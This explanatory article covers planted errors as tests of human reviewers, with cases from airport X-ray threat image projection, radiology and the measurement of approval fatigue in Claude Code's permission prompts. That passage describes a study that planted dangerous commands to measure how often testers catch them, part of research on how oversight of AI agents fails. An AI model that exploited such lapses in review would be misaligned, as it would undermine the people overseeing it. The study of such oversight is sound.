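# Planted errors as tests of human reviewers under automation

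## Why a low override rate says little about reviewers' attention

A planted item is a case with a known right answer that an organisation slips into a reviewer's ordinary work. At an airport, for example, software may add the image of a pistol to the X-ray of a suitcase. The reviewer doesn't know which cases are planted, but the organisation does, so it can count how often the reviewer gets them right. Many airports plant items routinely, and radiology, auditing and software testing have their own versions, often called "seeding". More recently, researchers have begun to plant the mistakes of AI systems.

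Planted errors address a problem with a common arrangement in which a machine proposes something, such as a diagnosis or a computer command, and a person approves or rejects it. Most proposals are fine, so reviewers approve most of them. The organisation keeps reviewers to stop the few bad ones and wants to know whether they would. Often its only evidence is a log of clicks, in which an approval looks the same whether the reviewer studied the proposal for a minute or never read it.

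The override rate is the share of all machine decisions that the reviewer rejects or changes, and anyone can compute it from the log. A low rate alone is not enough to conclude that the machine is good, as people who trust it do, or that the reviewer has stopped looking, as sceptics do.

### The arithmetic of rejections

Rejections come from two places. The reviewer catches some wrong decisions, and throws out some right ones by mistake:

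r = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Here r is the override rate and p is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong (psychologists call it the prevalence of bad cases). The catch rate, h, is the share of bad items that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of good items that the reviewer rejects. The organisation sees r and has to guess at the other three, and very different guesses fit. Take two organisations that each handle 100,000 decisions:

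| | Good machine, careful reviewer | Poor machine, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error share (p) | 1% | 10% |
| Catch rate (h) | 90% | 9% |
| False rejection rate (f) | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 900 | 900 |
| Right decisions rejected | 99 | 99 |
| **All rejections** | **999** | **999** |
| **Wrong decisions approved** | **100** | **9,100** |

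Both reviewers have an override rate of 1.0%, but errors that got through review make up 0.1% of all decisions in the first organisation and 9.1% in the second.

A manager who rechecked every rejection could not tell the two organisations apart, because 900 of the 999 are justified in both columns. The organisations differ only in their approvals. Rechecking a random sample of approvals would soon reveal the problem in the second organisation, where about one in eleven is bad. In the first, one in a thousand is bad, so finding ten errors would mean rechecking about ten thousand approvals, and whoever did it would have to be more reliable than the original reviewer.

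A reviewer who rejects one proposal in a hundred at random, without reading any of them, also has an override rate of 1%. For this reviewer h = f = 1%, so r is 1% for every value of p.

### A real rate: 93% approval

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, asked users by default for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 7% override rate fits that account, but it fits equally well with a careful user whose assistant proposes something objectionable about 7% of the time. A user may also reject a safe command because it is not the one they wanted, and whether that counts as a catch or a false rejection depends on how "wrong" is defined.

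Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had reached 97% by August 2026, so the rejection rate had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. A better assistant makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p, so r can fall even if users' attention holds steady, though users may also have become less attentive. The remaining prompts are also a filtered set. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. The count leaves out the approvals those users would have given to the skipped prompts.

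Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, and it takes this as a sign that users push back when they are paying attention. The comparison is suggestive, but plans are partly a matter of taste, and they may deserve rejection far more often than single commands do.

### What planted items add

Planting items avoids this problem because it gives h directly. If an organisation plants 50 known-bad items, which the reviewer ought to reject, and the reviewer rejects 30, the catch rate on those items is 60%. This calculation does not involve p, the machine's own error rate. Given r, h and f, one can also solve the formula for p.

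Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped the text of one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. 143 of them refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%.

It is unclear how far that number carries over to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something broke, which probably lowered the figure, but knowing about an evaluation should have raised it. Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it published the result as part of its argument for replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the commands were flagrant, and 13.6% is hard to reconcile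 with the idea that most people read what they approve. A reviewer who misses flagrant commands is unlikely to do better on a subtle bug. The catch rate for planted items is a good estimate of the real catch rate only as far as those items resemble the machine's real errors.

A catch rate by itself also overrates reviewers who reject a lot. Someone who rejects everything scores 100% but is useless. To find f, an organisation needs known-good items, which are planted items that the reviewer should approve. Ordinary work is an imperfect substitute because nobody knows for certain which items are good, so a rejection that looks mistaken may have been right. It comes close where bad cases are very rare and somebody checks whether each rejection was right, as when an airport officer opens a flagged bag.

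Anthropic published its testers' catch rate but not how often they rejected harmless prompts. If they rejected about 3% of them, in line with the rejection rate in ordinary use, around 30 of the 143 catches would have happened with a harmless command too. Anthropic had published both kinds of figure for an earlier version of its classifier, which blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had overstepped.

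### Sensitivity and criterion

If we know both h, the share of bad items a reviewer catches, and f, the share of good items they wrongly reject, we can ask whether the reviewer is good at telling bad items from good ones or just quick to reject. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of bad items and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, while a colleague catches 80% and wrongly rejects 5%. The colleague catches more bad items but also rejects more good ones, so it isn't obvious which of them is better at telling the two apart.

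The usual tool here is signal detection theory, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out its formulas. The theory treats each item as arousing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad items arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects an item when the suspicion passes a threshold, the criterion. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

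d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. Sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the reviewer's average suspicion of bad items and of good items. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how far the reviewer's threshold for rejecting an item lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

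The reviewer with 60% and 1% has a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 1.0, and the colleague has a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0.4. They are about equally good at seeing errors, but the colleague is readier to object. The two reviewers in the table do differ in how well they see errors. The careful one has a d′ of 4.4 and a c of 0.9, and the careless one has a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 2.2.

These figures lean on an assumption, that suspicion varies as much among good items as among bad ones. In baggage screening it seems to be false. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners judge X-ray images under two instructions, to decide as they normally would and to be more liberal in rejecting. Their d′ was lower under the liberal instruction, although a sound measure of sensitivity should not have moved.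 A likely reason is that prohibited items differ a good deal in how hard they are to spot, so suspicion spreads more widely among bad bags than among good ones. Sterchi and colleagues recommend computing a corrected measure as well:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(h) − s·z(f)]

with s, the ratio of the two spreads, at 0.5. (With s at 1 the formula gives back d′.)

The correction matters most when f is tiny, as it is in most review of machine output. The careful reviewer in the table has a d_a of 3.6, while the careless one has a d_a of 0.24, down from a d′ of 1.7. By d′, the careless reviewer sees errors reasonably well and is too timid to reject them, but by d_a they can barely tell good output from bad. The value of 0.5 comes from baggage screening, and other kinds of review may need a different one, so it is safer to publish h and f alongside any single score.

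### Why attention fails: vigilance and automation bias

Two bodies of research explain why h might be low even for a competent person. The older one concerns vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events over a long period of watching or checking. It began with British airborne radar observers in the Second World War, who searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, reports that these observers were trained and highly motivated but missed more and more blips on their screens as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

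Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the substitute Mackworth built for the radar screen. A pointer moved one step a second around a blank white face and occasionally skipped a step, 12 times in 20 minutes. That is one movement in a hundred, the same prevalence as in the first column of the table. Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then drifted further down over the rest of a two-hour session. A 30-minute break restored it completely, and a telephone call urging the watcher to try harder did the same for a time.

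A rest or a phone call does not improve eyesight, and later work supports the suspicion that eyesight was not the problem. According to the National Academies chapter, sensitivity (d′) hardly drops during the watch in many vigilance experiments. Instead, the criterion rises, meaning that people become less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. Real losses of sensitivity seem to occur only under very demanding conditions, such as faint signals or a fast stream of events. Similarly, factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute this mostly to the criterion, so sharpening the inspectors' perception would not address the main cause.

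This is also where the idea of planting errors comes from. If people stop reporting signals because they are rare, adding artificial ones makes them more common. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested doing this for radar operators and industrial inspectors, and R. T. Wilkinson published an experiment on it the same year.

Automation bias is a different failure, in which a person follows a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, adopts this definition. The bias can lead to a commission error, where the person follows a wrong recommendation, or an omission error, where the person overlooks a problem because the machine failed to flag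 it. A reviewer who approves a machine's bad proposal makes a commission error.

A missed planted item does not show whether the reviewer was tired or had automation bias. A tired reviewer has stopped looking, while one with automation bias may be alert but look at the machine's answer instead of the evidence. Rest helped Mackworth's watchers, but there is no obvious reason it should help someone who trusts the machine too much. The pattern of misses over time gives a hint about the cause. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, which looks like a vigilance decline. But each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

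### Announced tests, covert tests and planted items

Planting errors in live work is easy to confuse with two other ways of testing reviewers, and US airports use all three. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks its officers.

Every year officers take a test on X-ray images, away from the checkpoint. Those who still fail after two or three attempts can lose their jobs. Officers know they are being tested and try hard, so the test measures the best they can do.

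The TSA also runs about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which local role players try to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. These are the most realistic of the three, but they test the scanner, the officer at the screen and the officers who search bags and pat people down together, so a failure does not by itself show who or what failed. The tests are also spread across the whole country, so any one officer faces few of them.

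The planted items come from threat image projection (TIP), software that adds images of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real passenger bags. Managers check each officer's score monthly, and officers who fall below a target percentage, which the TSA keeps secret, have to take remedial training. TIP comes closest to measuring the h in the formula, since it records how a particular person performs during ordinary work, without warning. But it also raises the share of bags that contain a threat and gives officers feedback, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* treats both as ways of improving detection. An officer's score may therefore overstate how well that officer would perform without TIP.

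The announced annual test and the planted images are most useful when compared. An officer who does well on the test but badly on the planted images can recognise a gun and has probably stopped looking for one. If the officer does badly on both, the problem is more likely a lack of skill.

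## How planted items are made and put into the work

Threat image projection (TIP) edits a threat into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. This is easier than making the result look like something a person might really carry and ensuring that the actual bag still gets a proper check afterwards.

### TIP at one European airport

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses four years of TIP records from the cabin-baggage checkpoints of a European airport and describes the set-up in enough detail to follow each step.

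The software drew its threats from a library of X-ray pictures, each showing an object with no bag around it. The airport had one library for machines that show a bag from a single angle and another for machines that show it from two. Each library held about 1,000 pictures, of which 600 to 650 showed improvised bombs. The rest showed guns, knives and a small group of other items. Every object appeared in four pictures taken from different angles, so each library covered about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures every year.

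Real bombs almost never turn up at a checkpoint, so the mix of threats in the library presumably reflects how much damage each could do rather than how often it appears. A screener's overall score therefore mostly measures how well they find bombs.

Screeners rotated among four positions at the checkpoint, usually about every 20 minutes. At the X-ray screen, each screener logged in with a personal ID so that the system could link each response to a person. The software then projected a threat at a random position onto about 2.9% of the bags. The screeners knew that the airport monitored them this way.

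A screener who saw what looked like a knife pressed a button, and a message immediately showed whether the image contained a projected threat. If it did, the screener had to examine the image again without the projection, because the passenger's bag might contain a real knife as well. If it did not, officers searched the bag by hand or checked it for traces of explosive. When a screener let a projected threat through, the system logged a miss.

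Over the four years, 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million planted images, or roughly 1,650 each. A planting rate of 2.9% implies that they screened more than 40 million bags.

### Projected threats and whole-bag images

A fictional threat item is an X-ray picture of a threat without a bag, while a combined threat image shows a whole bag with the threat already inside. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain that the choice between them depends on where the screener sits. At a cabin-baggage checkpoint, the screener works next to the belt and can see the passengers and their luggage, so a bag that existed only on the screen would obviously be fake. Many screeners of checked baggage work out of sight of the bags, so they can be shown a fictitious bag among the real ones.

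Nobody knows in advance how hard a projected threat will be to spot, because the software may put the same pistol in a half-empty tray or behind a laptop and a tangle of cables. A whole-bag image always shows the threat in the same place under the same clutter, so its makers can inspect it beforehand and throw it out if it looks wrong or turns out to be far too easy.

Whole-bag images also allow an accurate measure of the false rejection rate, because a library can include bags known to be harmless. Hofer and Schwaninger studied a library for checked baggage with 64 improvised bombs, which police experts had chosen to represent the range of types. Each bomb appeared in eight bags of different difficulty, as rated by eight X-ray experts, and each bag also appeared without its bomb. Half of the 1,024 images were therefore harmless, and when one of the 74 screeners rejected one of these, the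 airport knew it was a mistake.

Projected threats do not allow this, because the other bags belong to real passengers and an alarm over one of them may be correct. The cabin-baggage system that Hofer and Schwaninger examined recorded correct and false alarms in the same way. It also did not record the harmless bags that screeners correctly let through, so the researchers had to estimate the number of bags used to calculate each alarm rate.

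Even a rough false-alarm rate is useful when comparing screeners. Among the 333 cabin-baggage screeners in the study, this rate ranged from 0% to 19% on bags without a planted threat. Two screeners who each catch 90% of the planted threats get the same TIP score, but if one flags 1% of ordinary bags and the other flags 19%, their d′ values are 3.6 and 2.2.

To correct the screener's results, Hofer and Schwaninger propose that the airport separately record each case in which an alarm led to a real prohibited item, and count it as a hit instead of a false alarm. Officers already open suspicious bags, so this would add little extra work.

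### What European rules require

A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2015 sets the rules for airports in the European Union. The system must not give any sign that a planted image is coming or has appeared until it shows the screener the result. Threats must appear evenly across the image, not in a fixed position, and only authorised people may manage the system. Where an airport uses whole-bag images, the screener must not be able to see the bags going into the machine.

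The screener must get a feedback message after catching a planted image, missing one, or reacting to a bag that contains none, and when the software visibly fails to project an image. The message stays until the screener clears it. After a catch or a miss, it appears together with the image.

The regulation also aims to keep screeners from relying on memory. With whole-bag images, the system and the size of its library must reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same image twice within 12 months. This is hard if the software picks images at random, as the systems in Hofer and Schwaninger's study did. A screener at the European airport saw about 400 planted images a year, and 400 random draws from a library of 1,000 include about 70 repeats. The rule did not apply to that airport because it used projected threats, which appear in a different bag each time. A system for whole-bag images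 needs either a much larger library or a log of what each screener has already seen.

TIP can also count as training, but only with a large library. Screeners normally need at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. An airport may replace this with TIP if its library holds at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 1,000 images of 250 objects per library, so under these rules it could use TIP to measure its screeners but not to replace their training. Classroom training may use the TIP images that screeners miss most often.

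Screeners with low scores have to do additional training, according to Buser and colleagues, and some airports add their own rewards or penalties. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that at many airports, screeners who fall below the minimum cannot return to the screen until they pass a test on X-ray images. X-ray screeners must also recertify at least every three years, through a standard image test and an evaluation of their performance at work. The European Commission has amended the regulation since 2015, including its provisions on training and recertification.

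National authorities have to check that the planted images are realistic and relevant and that the libraries are up to date. In Britain, now outside the EU, the Department for Transport (2025) similarly approves TIP libraries for screening equipment and publishes a list of them, which it was still updating in December 2025. The department's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2023) advises operators to check with manufacturers which library works with each type of machine.

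### Planting an alarm: the CTX 5000

In the 1990s, aviation security began using machines to judge bags before screeners did, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to use TIP with these machines too. Cormier and Fobes (1996) set out how in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*.

The CTX 5000, made by InVision, examined checked baggage by computed tomography (CT), which builds a picture of an object from X-ray slices. Software searched the slices for explosives. If it found nothing, the machine cleared the bag without a screener's decision. If it found something suspicious, the machine raised an alarm, and a screener received the images, an outline of the suspect region and figures such as the region's density and mass. The screener cleared the bag or declared it suspect. The machine raised alarms on many more harmless bags than staff could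 search by hand, so much of the screener's job was overruling its alarms.

A real bomb would reach the screener with an alarm attached, so the plan called for images of whole bags with their alarms and accompanying data. Of these images, 80% would show a bag containing a bomb, with a true alarm, and the rest would show a harmless bag with a false alarm. The trial was to start with one planted alarm for every 75 bags, within a range of one in 50 to one in 100. The spacing would vary because research on learning suggested that an irregular schedule works much better than a fixed one.

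The plan is also clear about which part of the system such a test measures. A bomb that the machine overlooks never reaches the screener, so

system catch rate = machine's catch rate × screener's catch rate on true alarms

If the scanner flags 95% of bombs and the screener confirms 80% of those alarms, together they stop 76% of bombs. Planted alarms measure the screener's 80%. Even if the screener had a perfect score on them, the 5% of bombs that the scanner cleared would still get through.

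Under Cormier and Fobes's minimum standard, a screener contributes something only by calling true alarms suspect more often than false ones. A screener who clears both kinds equally often only makes the machine less sensitive, as clearing alarms at random would. The test therefore needs planted false alarms as well as planted bombs.

Another comparison was meant to show whether screeners could recognise the planted images. Planted false alarms and the machine's own false alarms both involve harmless bags, so screeners should call them suspect equally often. If they called the planted ones suspect more often, they would be reacting to something other than the contents of the bag. A screener who could recognise a planted alarm would have good reason to call it suspect without studying it, since 80% of planted alarms contained a bomb and practically none of the machine's own did. The plan also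 asked specialists to look for visible differences, and screeners to report any they had noticed.

The FAA had few images, so the plan included a test of whether screeners would remember them. The full trial needed 150 images with bombs and 54 without, for at most 76 days of work. In the fourth week of a pilot in San Francisco, four screeners were to look at 16 images, half of them from the first week, and rate how sure they were that they had seen each one before.

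The main trial was small, with 10 to 15 newly trained screeners expected at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. Cormier and Fobes accepted that they could not find the best planting rate this way, only one that was practical and seemed to help. They also noted that screeners sometimes settled an alarm with a supervisor, so those results reflect both people's decisions.

### TIP beside automated clearing

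Simpson, who heads training at Smiths Detection, writes in *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation* that in many airport security operations AI resolves most routine screening decisions, and that screeners increasingly see only the cases about which the system is uncertain. Smiths Detection sells scanners and the training for them, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but the European rules already provide for "auto-clear" software, which clears simple images without threats and passes to a screener any image that may contain a threat or is too complex to analyse.

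Auto-clear software could undo TIP by clearing the planted images, or by flagging them before anyone could look for them. The regulation prevents the first by forbidding the software to clear any planted image. Every planted image therefore reaches a person, so planted threats are more common among the images screeners see than in the baggage as a whole. If threats are projected onto 29 of 1,000 bags, the 2.9% rate of the European airport, and the software clears half of the other 971, the screener sees about 515 images, and 5.6% of them contain a planted threat. To keep the rate at 2.9%, an airport would have to plant about half as many.

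The rule may also give screeners a new clue. If a half-empty tray that the software would normally clear appears on the screen, an alert screener could guess that it contains a threat, either planted or real. Projecting threats only onto bags that the software has already decided to send to a screener would avoid this, but screeners would then never be tested on simple bags.

Projecting a convincing bomb into a bag is harder with CT scanners. In a flat X-ray image objects overlap, and it is often unclear which is in front. CT removes most of the overlap, so a projected bomb that cuts through the heel of a shoe should be easier to recognise as a fake, and the projection has to fit among the bag's contents from every side. Whole-bag images avoid the problem because the bomb can be in the bag during the scan, but they do not work where screeners can see the luggage.

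The best measurements of TIP come from older equipment. The machines in Buser and colleagues' data had no automated explosives detection, and the researchers excluded records from several new systems that the airport tried during the four years. Their findings apply to a checkpoint where software clears half the bags only if screeners treat the remaining half as they used to treat all of them.

### How planted items give themselves away

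An artefact is a visible flaw that shows an item to be artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examines how many TIP images have one. The researchers first interviewed nine screeners and worked through a list of flaws that the projection process might cause. The software might put a threat in an impossible place, so that it seems to pass through a solid object. It might set the threat at an odd angle, such as a bomb floating at 45 degrees above a laptop lying flat. It might also get the colour, size, sharpness or edges of the threat wrong.

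Five of the nine had noticed problems with position or angle, and few had noticed the other problems. Four said that some images were technically fine but showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Nobody reported any clue outside the image, such as a noise from the computer or a short delay.

In the main study, 51 other screeners rated 600 images sampled from 14 machines at one airport. Half the images were from winter and half from summer, because passengers pack differently in the two seasons. At least 12 screeners rated each image. They found artefacts of place or angle in 24% of the images and unrealistic scenarios in 26%, and 34% had at least one of these problems. Flaws in colour, size and edges mattered little, because few screeners saw them and usually only one screener saw any given flaw.

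The flaws were concentrated in images of trays. When the software had projected the threat onto loose things in a tray, such as shoes, a jacket or a wallet, 65% of the images had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% for bags, suitcases and backpacks. Little in a tray can hide a bomb, and the few objects lie flat and in order, so a bomb at the wrong angle stands out.

These ratings came from screeners who had just had an hour's introduction to artefacts and then spent hours examining images to find them. When the same screeners gave their general impression of an image first, they called only 14% of the images artificial. A screener at a busy checkpoint, with seconds for each bag, probably notices fewer still, though an earlier ethnographic study reported that screeners recognised some planted images because they looked artificial.

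*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tests whether artefacts raise scores. In a simulated checkpoint, 83 new screeners each judged the same 600 images, a quarter of which contained a threat. The researchers also removed the projected threat from every image and showed the bare bag to a different group of screeners. They then estimated how much the screeners' ratings of place and angle, among other things, affected the chance of missing a threat.

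Screeners found threats shown at an odd angle more easily, but the study found no reliable effect for threats in an impossible place. The researchers calculated that without the angle flaws, screeners would miss the affected images 6.5 percentage points more often. Only about one image in six had the flaw, so the overall miss rate would rise by about 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

An error of one point hardly matters to a manager who wants to know the workforce's average performance. However, the estimate covers only bad angles. It leaves out unrealistic scenarios, such as the gun on the purse, which were at least as common as artefacts. For images with a bad angle, the 6.5-point gap is large compared with the average miss rate of 11.7%. The experiment also cannot show why an odd angle helps. Screeners may recognise a fake, or they may notice any object that lies crooked among straight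 ones. If the second explanation is right, they would also notice a real bomb lying crooked, so they deserve the higher score.

Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting threats onto bags of moderate complexity, where artefacts are much rarer. That should work, but if the software never uses trays, screeners who notice have a reason to relax whenever a tray comes along, and a smuggler can use a tray too. Placing the threats better would be safer, because it keeps every kind of baggage in the test.

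### Fictitious patients in a radiology department

Like baggage screeners, radiologists search X-ray images for something that is often absent, but a convincing fake patient is harder to create than a fake suitcase. An image arrives with a name, a record number and perhaps earlier examinations, and the radiologist's report goes to a doctor who may act on it.

*Unbiased review of digital diagnostic images in practice* (Fotenos, Safdar and colleagues, 2013) describes a program called CreateAPatient, which worked inside one institution's live systems for managing patient records and for storing and displaying images. The researchers attached seven chest X-rays known to contain lung nodules to fictitious patients and mixed them into the routine work of six board-certified radiologists during evening on-call shifts. None of the six reported noticing anything unusual.

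The researchers also tested the disguise on 20 other people, radiologists and information technology staff, who did no better than guessing when asked to pick out the fictitious cases. This supports what the six remembered, but there were only seven images. A radiologist who saw one of them in an evening had little chance to notice a pattern. Staff would have a much better chance at a hospital that planted cases every day for a year.

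Radiologists dictated reports on fictitious patients in the normal way, but the system blocked those reports from entering the database of real records. Fotenos and colleagues found no sign that any report had spread beyond its intended place or disturbed the care of real patients. Airport screeners guard against the same problem by examining the passenger's bag again after the projected threat has disappeared. Where the work has consequences, whoever plants an item must be able to remove it before anyone acts on it.

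Even when the database is blocked, a planted finding can reach the doctor in charge, because radiologists telephone urgent findings. When *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* surveyed members of the Association of University Radiologists about fictional patients, 84% of respondents named confusion over such calls as a barrier, 89% named the time it would take from clinical work, and 72% named fear of liability in court. Nearly two thirds thought radiologists would be distracted by wondering which patients were real.

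In a survey about using fictional patients to monitor performance, 44% of respondents disagreed with the idea and 31% agreed. Only 153 of 1,503 members replied, so those percentages are a poor guide to the profession's views, but the list of obstacles does not depend on the response rate. A planted item interrupts an airport screener for a few seconds, whereas a fictional patient takes as long to read as a real one, which can be a good part of an hour for a detailed scan.

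### Past errors, altered cases and difficulty

Known-bad items are either past errors or good cases that have been altered. The radiology pilot used real images of abnormalities and changed only the patient. TIP adds a threat to a harmless bag. Software can now do the same in medicine. AuntMinnieEurope's *New study shows how AI boosts radiologist perception training* describes an application that inserts simulated lung nodules into chest X-rays, with features the user chooses, and then grades the user's answers. Users of this training tool know that the nodules are there, but the same technique could supply planted items.

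Past errors have the advantage of being real, but they are a biased selection, because an organisation can reuse only the errors that somebody eventually found. The errors that nobody noticed would be the most useful for testing reviewers. Without them, the reused errors tend to be easier to catch than the ones that get through.

Altered cases let the maker choose any type of error, including one that has not happened yet, so airports can test whether screeners detect bombs without waiting for a real one. But the maker also chooses how hard the item is and may have no real errors to compare it with. Altered cases also contain artefacts of the alteration, which past errors do not have.

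Whichever source an organisation uses, the people who pick the items know the answers, which makes the errors look more obvious than they are. Fotenos and colleagues describe a reviewer who looked at 20 mammograms of women whose cancers had come to light only after a screening examination that raised no suspicion. The reviewer reported something abnormal in 3 of the 20 when the names were removed and the images were mixed among normal ones, and in 17 when the same images came unmixed and with clinical information. In a lawsuit over a missed spinal injury, all four of the plaintiff's expert witnesses held that a competent radiologist should have seen it, but none of 31 outside radiologists noted a suspicion of it when they met the same scan among five others. A committee that rates its planted items as "moderately difficult" with the answers in front of it has probably chosen very hard ones.

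Difficulty matters because a catch rate is an average over easy and hard items. Suppose half of a machine's real errors are obvious and half are subtle, and a reviewer catches 95% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. The reviewer's real catch rate is 62.5%. If 90% of the planted errors are obvious, the reviewer scores 88.5% on them, and the organisation concludes that about one error in nine gets through when the true figure is more than one in three. The difference in difficulty is enough to cause this mistake, even if the reviewer is competent and the planted errors are realistic.

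The remedy is to measure difficulty instead of guessing it. An airport can do this as a by-product of TIP, by dividing the number of times screeners missed a threat picture by the number of times the software projected it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* did so with a year of records, in which each picture was shown at least 29 times and about 375 times on average. This miss rate shows how hard the object is to recognise from that angle, across all the bags in which it appeared. Cormier and Fobes planned something similar on a small scale, with two sets of 30 test images and a rule for swapping images between the sets until screeners did equally well on both.

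The right difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. An item that everybody catches or everybody misses doesn't help rank reviewers. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, the cabin-baggage library was so easy that nearly all screeners scored close to the maximum, and the researchers suggest considering dropping the easiest and hardest items. But if the aim is to estimate how many real errors get through, dropping those items makes the estimate wrong, because some real errors are very easy or very hard to catch.

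An organisation can serve both aims with one set of items if it records the catch rate separately for each level of difficulty. It can then compare reviewers on the middle levels and, for the estimate, weight every level by its share of real errors. For errors that nobody catches, the only source for these weights is a careful second check of a sample of approved cases.

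## Whether planted items keep reviewers alert

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Planting errors makes errors more common, so besides measuring reviewers, it might help them catch more of the real ones.

### How rarity causes misses

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search artificial X-ray images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained a target, and 30% when only 1% did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite these figures and list later experiments that found the same pattern in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and tumours in mammograms.

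In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe compares the effect of rare targets to looking for lions. Someone who watches for lions in a city park glances around briefly and ignores a patch of light brown fur that would alarm them on the Serengeti. Wolfe and Van Wert later built a model around these two habits, in which people searching for rare targets give up sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target.

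This differs from the failure Mackworth studied, where the signal, a skip of a clock pointer, was gone in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and baggage screeners look at images that stay on the screen until they choose to move on. A machine's proposal also stays on the screen until the person reviewing it clicks.

Some misses happen because people who have seen hundreds of empty images press "absent" by habit and notice the mistake a moment too late. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the effect disappears in simple searches if people can correct their last answer or have to wait before giving it, but that neither measure helps in harder searches. An undo button, or a delay before the approve button starts working, should therefore help with some habitual approvals but do little for errors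 that are hard to see.

When targets are rare, people might get worse at seeing them, or only become more reluctant to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 40 to 60% of the images contained a target with one in which 1 to 30% did. When targets were rare, people's reluctance to report one (the criterion) was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to detect targets (sensitivity, or d′) differed by 0.13 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. The criterion shifted about as much for professionals as for novices.

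The figure of 1.8 may be too high, because the smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments better explain this pattern. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Still, the direction of the shift is about as well supported as any finding in this literature.

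### Planted mammograms in a working clinic

Most of these experiments used volunteers who knew that nothing depended on their answers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used planted items to test specialists at work.

Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 100 mammograms, 50 from women with confirmed breast cancer and 50 from women who had shown no sign of it for at least two years afterwards. Some of the cancer mammograms dated from a year or two before the diagnosis, and a radiologist had called them normal at the time, but Birdwell could see the tumour in hindsight. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and record number and slipped them into a Boston hospital's screening work over nine months.

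Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience agreed to take part. They read screening mammograms in batches, hours or days after the examination, and each planted case went to only one radiologist. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case then learned that it was planted, while one who passed it as normal heard nothing. None reported recognising a planted case.

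About 0.3% of screening mammograms show cancer. The planted cases raised that share to about 1%, which implies a stream of roughly 7,000 mammograms in which one or two of every hundred were planted.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. Half of the cases in this session showed cancer, and the readers knew that they were in a study. To rule out memory effects, the researchers excluded from the comparison any case that a reader had already seen in the clinic.

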